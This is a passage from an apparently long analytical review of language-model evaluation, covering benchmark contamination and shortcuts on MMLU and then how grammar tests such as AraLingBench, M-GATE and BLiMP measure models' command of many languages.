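Other methods give very different contamination rates. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) used text matching on 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% as contaminated, with estimated score gains of three to five percentage points depending on the category. Reddy also hid a word or an option and asked six models to fill it in. This test found signs of memorization for 72.5% of the questions, but a model can often supply a missing word in a sentence that was not in its training data. The 13.8% figure is easier to defend, and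 it is close to an older figure for Llama 2, which *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) puts at over 16% of MMLU.

It is also hard to say what counts as cheating on knowledge questions. A model can learn a fact about the Peace of Westphalia just as well from a quiz site as from an encyclopedia. The score is misleading if the model can match the quiz question to its answer but can't use the fact anywhere else. Evaluators often reword questions to check for this.

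The advantage remains after rewording, however. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options and a correct answer that depended on a secret no model could work out. Singh then trained copies of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B so that, for every task, one copy had learned the secret and a matching copy had not. Copies without the secret scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure to the secret raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gains were almost the same after paraphrasing, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, but fell to 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed the names and structures in the task.

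This is strong evidence that exposure can cause gains, because each task is its own comparison. But the size of the gains doesn't carry over to MMLU, because Singh repeated each training record 32 times and the models had no other way to find the answers. A model that already knows most of the facts in MMLU has less to gain from seeing the questions.

Outsiders have trouble checking what the leading commercial models were trained on. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, had models predict words in a text, first alone and then preceded by similar texts from the same collection. The added texts usually improve predictions on unfamiliar material but tend to worsen them on memorized material. On 11 open models with known training data, the method ranked a collection the model had trained on above one it hadn't about 95% of the time.

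The method failed on newer models. Lau and colleagues tried it on five, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and MMLU looked no more familiar than texts from 2026. But other collections that the models had very probably seen didn't stand out clearly either, and the two Claude models mostly replied as a chatbot instead of continuing the text. The method also relies on changes in a model's predictions, and strong models already predict familiar text so well that few predictions change. The result therefore doesn't rule out that these models had seen MMLU.

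### Familiar sentence templates

A model might also recognize the grammatical pattern of a question without understanding all of its words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both consist of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb, and a model they tested still answered "France" to the second.

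To study this under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo-2 models on sentences linking pairs such as Paris and France, using a fixed template for each kind of fact. They then replaced words while keeping the template, or reworded the whole sentence. They also tried templates that the models had learned with a different subject. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave these shares of correct completions:

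| Change to the sentence | Usual template for the subject | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94% | 40% |
| synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| words with opposite meanings | 93% | 56% |
| random words of the same type | 13% | 24% |
| full rewording | 84% | 50% |

The third row is the most worrying, because reversing the sentence's meaning barely changed the answer. The drop between the columns suggests that the model had tied its facts to particular templates. But the template alone was not enough, since random words ruined the model's performance. The nonsense question about Paris is also an extreme case, and the training data was far more uniform than ordinary text. The experiment shows that a model can learn to tie facts to templates, but not how common this is.

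For existing models, the evidence is weaker. Shaib and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether tweets were positive or negative, and counted a prompt template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. When they reworded the prompts with synonyms, accuracy was 69% for familiar templates and 36% for the others. Part of this gap comes from the way they sorted the templates, because a close rewording of a prompt that worked tends to do better than a rewording of one that failed. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these templates, and they tested no reasoning models.

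The study did not use MMLU, so it doesn't estimate how much templates might add to an MMLU score. But it gives a reason to change the meaning of exam questions as well as their wording, and to check that the model's answers change too.

### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key penalize a model for being right, so they aren't a shortcut, but they can make a very high score suspicious. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model can score above 95% only by matching some of those wrong answers, through its own errors, lucky guesses or having seen the key.

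In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), by Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, reviewers checked a subset of MMLU for errors by hand, labeled each error by type and traced questions to their original sources where they could. They found too many errors to ignore, and these were hard to fix automatically, even with the labels. The ten models in the *BenchMarker* study averaged 81% on the resulting subset, MMLU-Redux, compared with 79% on the original test.

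Revising a benchmark can introduce new faults. Balepur and colleagues used language models to look for correct options that were marked wrong, and flagged 22% of MMLU-Pro questions, up from 10% for MMLU. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, "zero" is marked correct but "does not change" is marked wrong. The models agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so these rates are approximate.

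Poorly written questions can also change which model looks best. Across 12 benchmarks, leaving out questions with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and GPT-5 from first to second. Leaving out contaminated questions, or those with shortcuts, did not change the order of the ten models.

### Private, rewritten and free-response tests

Evaluators can prevent several of these shortcuts by removing the answer options. Chandak and colleagues had models answer in their own words and used another model to check each reply against the correct answer. Even small checking models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. On the GPQA Diamond questions that suited this format, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model they tested in 2025 got about 60%. Some models' rankings also changed.

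Shortcuts don't explain the whole drop, because options also help a model that does understand the question. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models often solved a problem first and tried again if their answer wasn't among the options, as a student might after making an arithmetic mistake.

Answer options can also mislead models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes a test of reasoning about what other people believe, on which reasoning models did substantially better without options. When given options, they tended to look for reasons to support one of them instead of working through the story. Qwen3-8B without reasoning, however, did worse when the options were removed, dropping from 55.7% to 51.0%.

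Each remedy deals with some routes and leaves others open:

| Route to a correct answer | Private questions | Rewritten questions | Free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues in the options | open | closed only if the new options are free of cues | closed |
| Favorite letters | open | closed if each question appears in several orders | closed |
| Contamination | closed while the questions stay secret | partly open | open |
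| Familiar templates | open | mostly closed if the sentence structure changes | open |

Of the three ways to score without understanding the question, contamination is the hardest to rule out for current models on a public test like MMLU. Letter preference matters little for the strongest models, and cues in the options probably add less than the options-only scores suggest. A private free-response test would address all three problems, but many existing questions can't be reused for it. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of the MMLU-Pro questions when they kept only those that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without options. The remaining questions leaned toward science and mathematics.

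## Do models with high scores fail tests of grammar?

A model could get most exam questions right while ignoring verb endings, so a high score on a knowledge benchmark doesn't establish that it knows grammar. Linguists can test grammar directly with questions in which one ending or one small word decides the answer. Models that do well on exams have failed some of these tests badly. Their results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the questions and how much text in the language the models were trained on.

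### A short test of Arabic

Most Arabic benchmarks test knowledge, but *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test command of the language itself. Five Arabic specialists at the American University of Beirut wrote 150 multiple-choice questions, 30 each on spelling, syntax, morphology (how words are formed and inflected), grammar and reading comprehension. Grammar and syntax overlap, so the team put any question that fitted several categories in the closest one. A senior linguist checked that every question had exactly one right answer.

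The team gave the test to 35 models. Two models that their developers had trained for Arabic, Yehia-7B and ALLaM-7B, came first with 74%. Random guessing would earn about 26%, and answering A every time would earn 34%. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Average | Spelling | Grammar | Morphology | Reading | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yehia-7B | 74.0 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 53.3 |
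| ALLaM-7B | 74.0 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.7 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Hala-9B | 54.7 | 63.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Hala-700M | 38.0 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 53.3 | 36.7 |

Zbib and colleagues cite Yehia-7B's 33-point gap between spelling and syntax as a sign of unbalanced ability. That gap is very uncertain because each category has only 30 questions. Its standard error is √(0.867 × 0.133/30 + 0.533 × 0.467/30), or about 0.11, which gives a margin of roughly 22 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 55 points. Averaged over all 35 models, the difference between spelling and syntax is only about 10 points.

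The syntax questions may also be harder. Zbib and colleagues give no scores for Arabic speakers, so we can't tell whether people find the two categories equally difficult. Three annotators rated each question as easy, medium or hard, but their ratings predicted the models' results poorly. The median score was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones.

The syntax questions barely distinguish between the models. The 35 syntax scores have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the models were equally able, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points on 30 questions. Luck could also explain why syntax scores correlate only weakly with the other categories (0.13 to 0.40), because scores that consist largely of luck would correlate weakly with anything. Zbib and colleagues instead infer from these correlations that syntax is a separate ability.

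### Does the Arabic test contradict the exam scores?

Zbib and colleagues conclude that models with high scores on knowledge benchmarks often have a poor command of Arabic. Their comparison of ten models only partly supports this. Scores on the language questions in AraLingBench correlate at 0.88 with scores on ArabicMMLU, a collection of over 14,000 exam questions, so models that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other. The correlation between AraLingBench and EXAMS, a set of school exam questions, is 0.78.

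Much of this agreement comes from three very small models that did badly on both tests. Without them, the correlation with ArabicMMLU falls to about 0.61. Five of the remaining models score between 64.9% and 66.3% on ArabicMMLU, yet their AraLingBench scores range from 54.7% for Hala-9B to 74.0% for Yehia-7B and ALLaM-7B. That 19-point difference is well outside its margin of error of about 11 points. Two models with nearly the same exam results can therefore differ a good deal on questions about the language.

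Another comparison raises doubts about the language questions themselves. MadinahQA also tests Arabic language and grammar, so it should correlate with AraLingBench more strongly than either does with ArabicMMLU. But across the ten models, its correlation is only 0.47 with AraLingBench and 0.69 with ArabicMMLU. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but AraLingBench needs better evidence of convergent validity before anyone treats it as the measure of Arabic grammar.

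Zbib and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.54 with ALRAGE, a test in which models answer with the help of retrieved documents. They suggest that retrieval can take the place of understanding. However, only six of the models have ALRAGE scores, all between 73% and 79%, so the correlation is weak evidence.

The models were also small. They came from a public leaderboard of open models, and those whose names give a size have at most 14 billion parameters. AraLingBench gives some evidence that small models can answer questions about Arabic school subjects better than questions about the Arabic language, but it gives no evidence about the models that lead today's rankings.

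### Thirty languages and the hardest sentences

The later *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) did test the leading models, in Arabic and 29 other languages. Three professional linguists per language wrote sentences around rules that English lacks. Each language has 100 sentences, half of them with an error, and the model answers yes or no when asked whether a sentence has any grammar or spelling issues. In the Finnish sentence "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" ("We were supposed to go to Thailand"), for example, the ending on the country's name is wrong, and the correct form is "Thaimaahan".

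Burkert and colleagues score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines four counts: errors the model flags (true positives, TP), correct sentences it accepts (true negatives, TN), correct sentences it flags (false positives, FP) and errors it misses (false negatives, FN).

> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect set of answers scores 1, a set with every answer reversed scores −1, and random guessing scores 0 on average. A model that says "yes" to everything gets half the sentences right but also scores 0.

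Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 had the best averages, both 0.36. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78% of the errors and accepted 58% of the correct sentences. On 50 sentences of each kind, that would be 39 true positives, 11 false negatives, 29 true negatives and 21 false positives. The model would be right on 68 of the 100 sentences, and the formula would give (39 × 29 − 21 × 11)/√(60 × 50 × 50 × 40), or about 0.37. Even at their best settings, 29 of the 53 models scored 0 or below, and the median was −0.02.

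Burkert and colleagues stress that models tend to miss errors rather than raise false alarms. This is true of the average model, which missed 56% of the errors and flagged 46% of the correct sentences. On these hard sentences, the two leading models had the opposite tendency. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22% of the errors but flagged 42% of the correct sentences, and Claude Fable 5 missed 28% and flagged 38%.

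### Why the scores are so low

Models that write fluent prose in dozens of languages averaged only 0.36, mostly because of how the linguists chose the sentences. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1) misjudged it. Burkert and colleagues then kept the sentences that the most models had misjudged.

This rule alone guarantees low scores for the panel. If at least two of the five models misjudge each sentence, the five can average at most 60% on the test, however well they judge ordinary sentences. Other models with similar weaknesses also do badly and can score far below 0. Qwen3-235B, which was not on the panel, came last at −0.34. Mistral Large 3 finished in the upper half even though it scored exactly 0 in German, Japanese, Polish and many other languages, which is the score a model would get by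 giving the same answer to every sentence.

Burkert and colleagues measured the effect by testing five models on 541 sentences from the same linguists that had fooled at most one panel model:

| Model | Sentences that fooled at most one panel model | M-GATE, average of 30 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
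| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.68 | −0.16 |

An MCC of 0.94 means the model classified about 97% of the sentences correctly. Burkert and colleagues describe these as ordinary errors and say their selection was not adversarial. But a set that leaves out every sentence misclassified by two or more models is easier than an unfiltered set, and a set of only those sentences is harder. A model's score on all the sentences the linguists wrote would lie between the two columns.

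Selecting sentences that models get wrong can also select mistakes in the answer key. If a linguist marks a good sentence as wrong, a model that correctly accepts it is recorded as fooled. Paying the linguists only for sentences that qualified adds to this risk. Two other linguists reviewed each sentence without knowing which models it had fooled, and either could reject it. About 17% of the candidates failed this review. But the reviewers saw the original linguist's label and explanation, and could see each other's responses, so some doubtful sentences may have survived. On the sentences that had fooled four or five panel models, even Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 scored slightly below 0.

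The low scores can't all come from faulty sentences or a biased panel. Burkert and colleagues rescored the models using only sentences that would have qualified without a given company's panel member. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others, but Google's gained only 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01, so the choice of panel doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The linguists more likely found real weaknesses that many models share.

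M-GATE has no human baseline either, and the linguists deliberately drew on mistakes that native speakers often make. They counted a sentence as wrong if it broke the rules of the language's official authorities or standard reference works. Some educated speakers would probably fail many of these items too. A model that accepts a common mistake may have learned very accurately how people write but have a weaker grasp of the prescribed rules.

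All three authors work for RWS, which sells translation and other language services. They conclude that businesses should not yet trust models to check grammar unsupervised where correctness is critical. That conclusion suits RWS, whose linguists do such work. The live sentences are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking them. However, Burkert and colleagues published the much higher scores on easier sentences and warned readers not to treat the main results as a measure of everyday grammar.

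M-GATE includes no knowledge benchmark, so it can't show how knowledge scores correlate with grammar scores. Its top results suggest that the two are related to some extent, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shares first place, also leads Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond. A model can therefore answer nearly all the questions on a graduate-level science benchmark, catch nearly all the easier grammatical errors in 30 languages, and still misjudge about a third of the sentences that linguists designed to fool language models.

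### English and models that reason

M-GATE also includes 100 sentences in English, the most common language in models' training data. These sentences test points of standard written American English, such as the subjunctive in "it is important that he go", agreement with collective nouns, and dangling modifiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.59 on them and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.49, both well above their averages across all languages.

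Letting a model reason before it answers made a large difference in English. These are the English scores of several models with and without reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.44 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.16 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.21 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.15 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
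| Mistral Small 4 | 0.14 | −0.16 |

On 100 sentences, a score has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the smaller changes in the table may be luck. The gains for GPT-5.4 and the two DeepSeek models are too large to be luck. These models could evidently apply rules of English when they reasoned before answering, although their immediate answers were worse than chance on these sentences.

Reasoning doesn't help every model. Averaged over all 30 languages, it lowered Grok 4.20's score from 0.20 to −0.03 and Mistral Medium 3.5's from 0.03 to −0.23. Both models translated better with reasoning, so it had not damaged their general command of other languages. Burkert and colleagues also checked that the software had read the answers correctly, and found that the models' judgments had become worse.

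Earlier studies of reasoning models and English syntax came to opposite conclusions. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by o3* (2025), Elliot Murphy, Evelina Leivada and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3-mini-high failed to generalize basic rules of phrase structure and did poorly at rating and explaining the acceptability of sentences. It also had trouble with sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine at first but make no coherent comparison.

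Gašper Beguš and colleagues were far more positive about OpenAI's o1 in *Large Linguistic Models* (2025). They asked models to draw syntactic trees, diagrams of how the words in a sentence group into phrases. The o1 model did this much better than the models without reasoning. It could also recognize recursion, where one clause sits inside another of the same kind, and could add another layer of it.

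The two results are compatible because the tasks are so different. Drawing a tree is an exercise from linguistics courses, and a model can follow the method step by step. The sentence about Russia requires a reader to notice that familiar-sounding words don't add up to a meaning. OpenAI has since replaced the models in both studies with much stronger ones, so the failures may no longer occur.

### Luxembourgish, from a grammar book

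*Do Large Language Models Grasp The Grammar?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on a published grammar of Luxembourgish, a language with far less text online than its neighbors German and French. GPT-5 extracted 673 points of grammar from the book and wrote 2,040 example sentences with English translations. GPT-5 then checked the sentences, and a language model wrote an ungrammatical version of each one that passed.

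Li and colleagues gave 13 models four tasks. In three of them, the models matched sentences with descriptions of their grammar. GPT-5 scored between 91% and 95% on these, and several open models came close. In the fourth, the models had to pick the acceptable sentence in each minimal pair. Guessing would give a score of 50%. GPT-5 scored 61%, and the other 12 models scored between 47% and 58%. After a correction for guessing, GPT-5's score was about 22%.

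Larger models were much better at translation but not at this task. Llama's score on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 1.7 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 26.5 for the version with 70 billion. Both versions got 51% of the minimal pairs right. Li and colleagues conclude that good translation does not prove a deep command of grammar.

Flaws in the minimal pairs may partly explain this result. A language model wrote the pairs, and local volunteers checked a sample of 50 to 100 sentences for the intended point of grammar, which they found in 98% of cases. They were not asked to confirm that the altered versions were ungrammatical. If both sentences in a pair are acceptable, even a perfect judge of Luxembourgish can only guess. But such pairs can't easily explain the whole result, because they would have to make up about 78% of the test for a perfect judge to score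 only 61%.

The volunteers' check also produced more direct evidence of weak grammar. Luxembourgish has a spelling rule, the Eifeler Regel, under which a word loses its final *n* before certain sounds. Li and colleagues report that violations of this rule accounted for 32% in the sentences GPT-5 had written. They still counted those sentences as correct because they weren't testing that rule. The mistakes were in the model's own writing, so a confusing question or a badly made pair can't explain them. A multiple-choice knowledge benchmark would not have revealed them, because the model answers with only a letter.

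### The effect of how much text a model has read

Models tend to do worse in languages with less training text, and Luxembourgish fits this pattern. Since most training data is unpublished, researchers often estimate the amount of training text in a language from that language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. About 41% of its pages are in English, 0.65% in Arabic and 0.0001% in Fijian.

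Burkert and colleagues compared these shares with scores on M-GATE's other main task, round-trip translation through one language at a time. Every language gets the same English sentences, so the scores are comparable. They correlate at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share, so each tenfold increase in text goes with a roughly equal gain in quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Maltese reached 0.74 with only 0.003% of the pages. Burkert and colleagues suggest this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which produces many carefully translated documents.

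M-GATE's grammar scores can't be compared in the same way, because the test uses different sentences for each language. Nearly all models did badly in Japanese, which has the third-largest share of the 30 languages, while most scored above 0 in Kinyarwanda, which has one of the smallest. The linguists had to find sentences that fooled the panel in every language, and those sentences may have to be more obscure in a language that models know well. The scores therefore don't show that models know Kinyarwanda better than Japanese.

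Other research does connect models' accuracy on grammar with the amount of text in a language. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) describe one such result in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*. It comes from MultiBLiMP, a test that compares the probabilities models give to the sentences in minimal pairs. Across 101 languages, accuracy on agreement correlated strongly with a language's frequency in Common Crawl.

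Arčon and colleagues asked models about the grammar of 2,660 languages. They took the correct answers from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a reference work that records, for example, whether adjectives come before or after nouns in each language. GPT-4o did best, with 36.7% correct. This was above chance, but always giving the most common answer among the world's languages would have done at least as well. The models did better on languages with a strong digital presence, and the size of a language's Wikipedia was among the best predictors of accuracy.

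These questions are closer to a knowledge benchmark than to a test of formal competence. Few English speakers could explain in a linguist's terms how English marks plurals, and a model could memorize the atlas without being able to write a sentence in most of the languages. The study shows that models know fewer facts about the grammar of languages with little text, which is related to using that grammar badly but is a separate problem.

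Invented words test the use of grammar more directly, because a model can't have memorized their forms and has to apply a rule. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked models and 160 people for the plurals of invented words, such as "sottle" in English. The six models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek, were about as accurate as the people in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. This is good evidence that even fairly old models can extend a simple rule to new material.

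The models did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. Pantelidou and colleagues attribute this to the size of the languages' communities, which they use as a stand-in for the amount of training data, and argue that the complexity of the grammar matters less. But these four languages are a poor choice for separating the two explanations. English has the simplest grammar and the largest community, and Spanish is second on both, so both explanations predict higher scores in those two languages. They disagree only about the order of Catalan and Greek, because Catalan has the simpler grammar but the smaller community. The broader surveys are better evidence that the amount of text matters.

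Newer models are catching up in the languages with the least text. In the ten M-GATE languages with the weakest support, the average translation score rose from 0.33 for models released in 2024 to 0.51 for those released by mid-2026, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues compared models over time on the same Nepali sentences and found that grammar scores also rose, although models released at about the same time still differed widely.

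## Does a failed grammar test show that the model lacks the grammar?

Many of the tests that models failed use questions about language, such as M-GATE's question of whether a sentence has any grammar or spelling issues. Researchers call such questions metalinguistic prompts. A model with good grammar can still answer them wrong if it hasn't learned what "grammatical" means or tends to answer "yes" whatever the sentence. Similarly, a four-year-old may say "the dogs are barking" correctly every time and still be baffled when asked whether the sentence is grammatical.

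Researchers can test a language model's grammar without asking it any questions. The model assigns a probability to every possible sentence, so they can check whether a grammatical sentence gets a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Questioning the model and comparing probabilities often give different results for the same model, and researchers disagree about which method to trust.

### Scoring a minimal pair

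The comparison works best with minimal pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the product of these is the probability of the sentence. The products are tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. With invented numbers (natural logarithms), the sums might look like this:

| Word | "The cats annoy Tim" | "The cats annoys Tim" |
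|---|---|---|
| The | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| cats | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| annoy / annoys | −9.5 | −12.1 |
| Tim | −7.0 | −6.8 |
| Total | −27.5 | −29.9 |

The grammatical sentence's log probability is higher by 2.4, which makes the sentence about 11 times as probable (e^2.4 ≈ 11), so the model passes. It would also pass if the difference were 0.01, because the grammatical sentence only has to be more probable than the ungrammatical one.

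This pair comes from *BLiMP*, a benchmark by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019). BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, on topics including agreement, irregular verb forms and the placement of words like "ever". About 20 people judged each pair in a sample. Individuals chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, and the majority chose it for 96.4% of the pairs. GPT-2, the best model tested, scored 81.5%.

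### The dispute over 80 sentences

In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three language models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical. The models did little better than chance and answered "yes" too often. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models failed to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) retested the same materials in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They wrote a counterpart for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, then compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. The models got all or nearly all of the pairs right for every construction except center embedding, which puts clauses inside one another, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". People scored only 47.1% on those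 sentences. Across individual sentences, the less probable a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the fewer people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two older OpenAI models, davinci2 and davinci3.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also questioned some of the labels. Dentella and colleagues had counted "themselves" as an error when it referred to one person, but some of the human participants accepted every such sentence. "Gary still perhaps drives to work" was also labeled ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted sentences of that type. A model that accepts these sentences is marked wrong even though many English speakers accept them too.

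The original comparison had also made people press one of two keys while letting the models answer in any form. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the people, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the original labels better than people did, while davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance.

These last two models are the best evidence that a model can know grammar and still fail a question about it, because their probabilities closely followed human judgments even though their answers were almost useless. But the retest also made the task easier, because the models had two sentences to compare, whereas Dentella and colleagues had shown them one at a time.

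### Why probability needs a comparison

Leivada, Günther and Dentella argued in a reply that a model's need for a comparison is a real difference from people, because a person can reject "The cats annoys Tim" without seeing the correct version. They also argued that if probability reflected grammar, a cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain why even a model with good grammar would have no such cutoff. The probability of a sentence depends on both its grammar and how likely people are to express its message. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The first is ungrammatical, but people seldom write about several moons.

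A simplified version of their mathematics shows why minimal pairs avoid this problem. Suppose the probability that a writer wants to express a certain message is *q*, the probability of making a grammatical error is *e*, and there are *N* equally likely errors. The correct sentence then has a probability of *q*(1 − *e*), and a version with one particular error has a probability of about *q* × *e*(1 − *e*)/*N*. Dividing the first by the second gives *N*/*e*, which doesn't depend on *q*. If *e* is 1% and *N* is 10, the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one, however strange the message. But two sentences with different messages can easily differ in *q* by a factor of a million, which is much larger than the effect of grammar.

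Hu, Wilcox and colleagues checked this with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. Both models gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in about 80% of English minimal pairs. The researchers then ignored the pairing and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. The figure never exceeded 75%, even after they adjusted for length and word frequency. Guessing would give 50%.

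The lack of a cutoff therefore doesn't show that a model lacks grammar. But Leivada and colleagues are right that people can judge a sentence on its own, and a sentence's raw probability is a poor substitute for that ability.

### What a question adds

Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that asking a model about grammar also tests other skills, such as following instructions. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues give the example of a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same grammar as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

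The size of this problem depends on how the tester asks. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) asked about the two sentences of each BLiMP pair separately and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes". This cancels much of the bias toward "yes". A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 95% for the grammatical sentence and 80% for the ungrammatical one would accept both in conversation, but it passes this test.

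Five of the six models scored higher this way than by sentence probability. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 77.1% to 88.9%, about the level of individual people. It scored 81.9% when it had to choose between sentences marked A and B. Asking a model questions therefore doesn't always underestimate its grammar, and sentence probability can miss knowledge that a well-designed question reveals.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) examined whether the two methods draw on the same knowledge. They tested 21 open-weight models on over a thousand English minimal pairs, using eight prompts. Every model beat chance by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they are identical, was about 0.25. For example,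 if each method is right on 85% of the pairs, the two would agree on 74.5% by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 means they agree on about 81%.

Song and colleagues then tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities. If it does, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They found no sign of this. A model's answers about grammar are informative, but they don't seem to report the probabilities it uses to generate text.

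Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by sentence probability, while larger ones did better when asked. Later researchers have cited this study as evidence that chat models have grammatical knowledge they can't express. That description fits the smaller models but not the larger ones.

A third method, used by He, Nie and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, is to train a simple classifier to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones using only the model's internal activity. On syntax, the classifier scored 97%, while asking the models directly gave 56.1% and using sentence probability gave a score in between. The researchers treat the classifier's score as the best measure of what a model knows, but a classifier can find information that the model never uses when it writes or answers. The models were also small, with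 7 or 8 billion parameters, and small models have the most trouble answering such questions.

### Beyond English

Song and colleagues tested only English. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) looked for the same gap in 101 languages. They used 121,305 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences from *MultiBLiMP 1.0*. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) created the pairs with a program that takes real sentences with grammatical annotations and changes the form of one word so that the subject and verb no longer agree.

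Chen and Jumelet tested six families of open-weight models. Each model came in a base version, which had learned only to predict text, and a post-trained version, which had further training to follow instructions and chat. They measured sentence probability in three ways: with the sentence alone, after a line in English naming the language, and after a similar line in the language itself. They also asked the models in English which of two sentences was correct, with reasoning switched off. These are the results for the largest post-trained model in each family, in percent, with sentences alone in the probability column:

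| Model | Sentence probability | Asked to choose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2 | 57.3 | 21.9 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6 | 54.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1 | 68.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4 | 80.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1 | 82.3 | −6.2 |

So the gap exists outside English, but its size varies greatly between models. The two smallest models have by far the largest gaps. Within the Gemma 3 family, the gap in the seven languages with the most text online shrank from 22.8 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter model to 3.8 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

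In the 36 languages with the least text, the post-trained models averaged only 62.5% by sentence probability, compared with 94.5% in the seven languages with the most. When a model does badly in one of these 36 languages by both methods, weak grammar is the most likely explanation. But even in these languages, sentence probability missed a little of what the models knew. A short introduction in the language itself raised the post-trained models' overall average from 78.3% to 80.6%, and the languages with little text gained the most.

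Chen and Jumelet also report that post-training damages grammar. Average accuracy, measured by sentence probability, fell from 81.9% to 78.3% after post-training. Gemma 4's accuracy fell the most, from 85.6% to 76.1%. For example, its base version gave "The points system acts as a guide" a higher probability than the same sentence with "act", but its post-trained version did the reverse.

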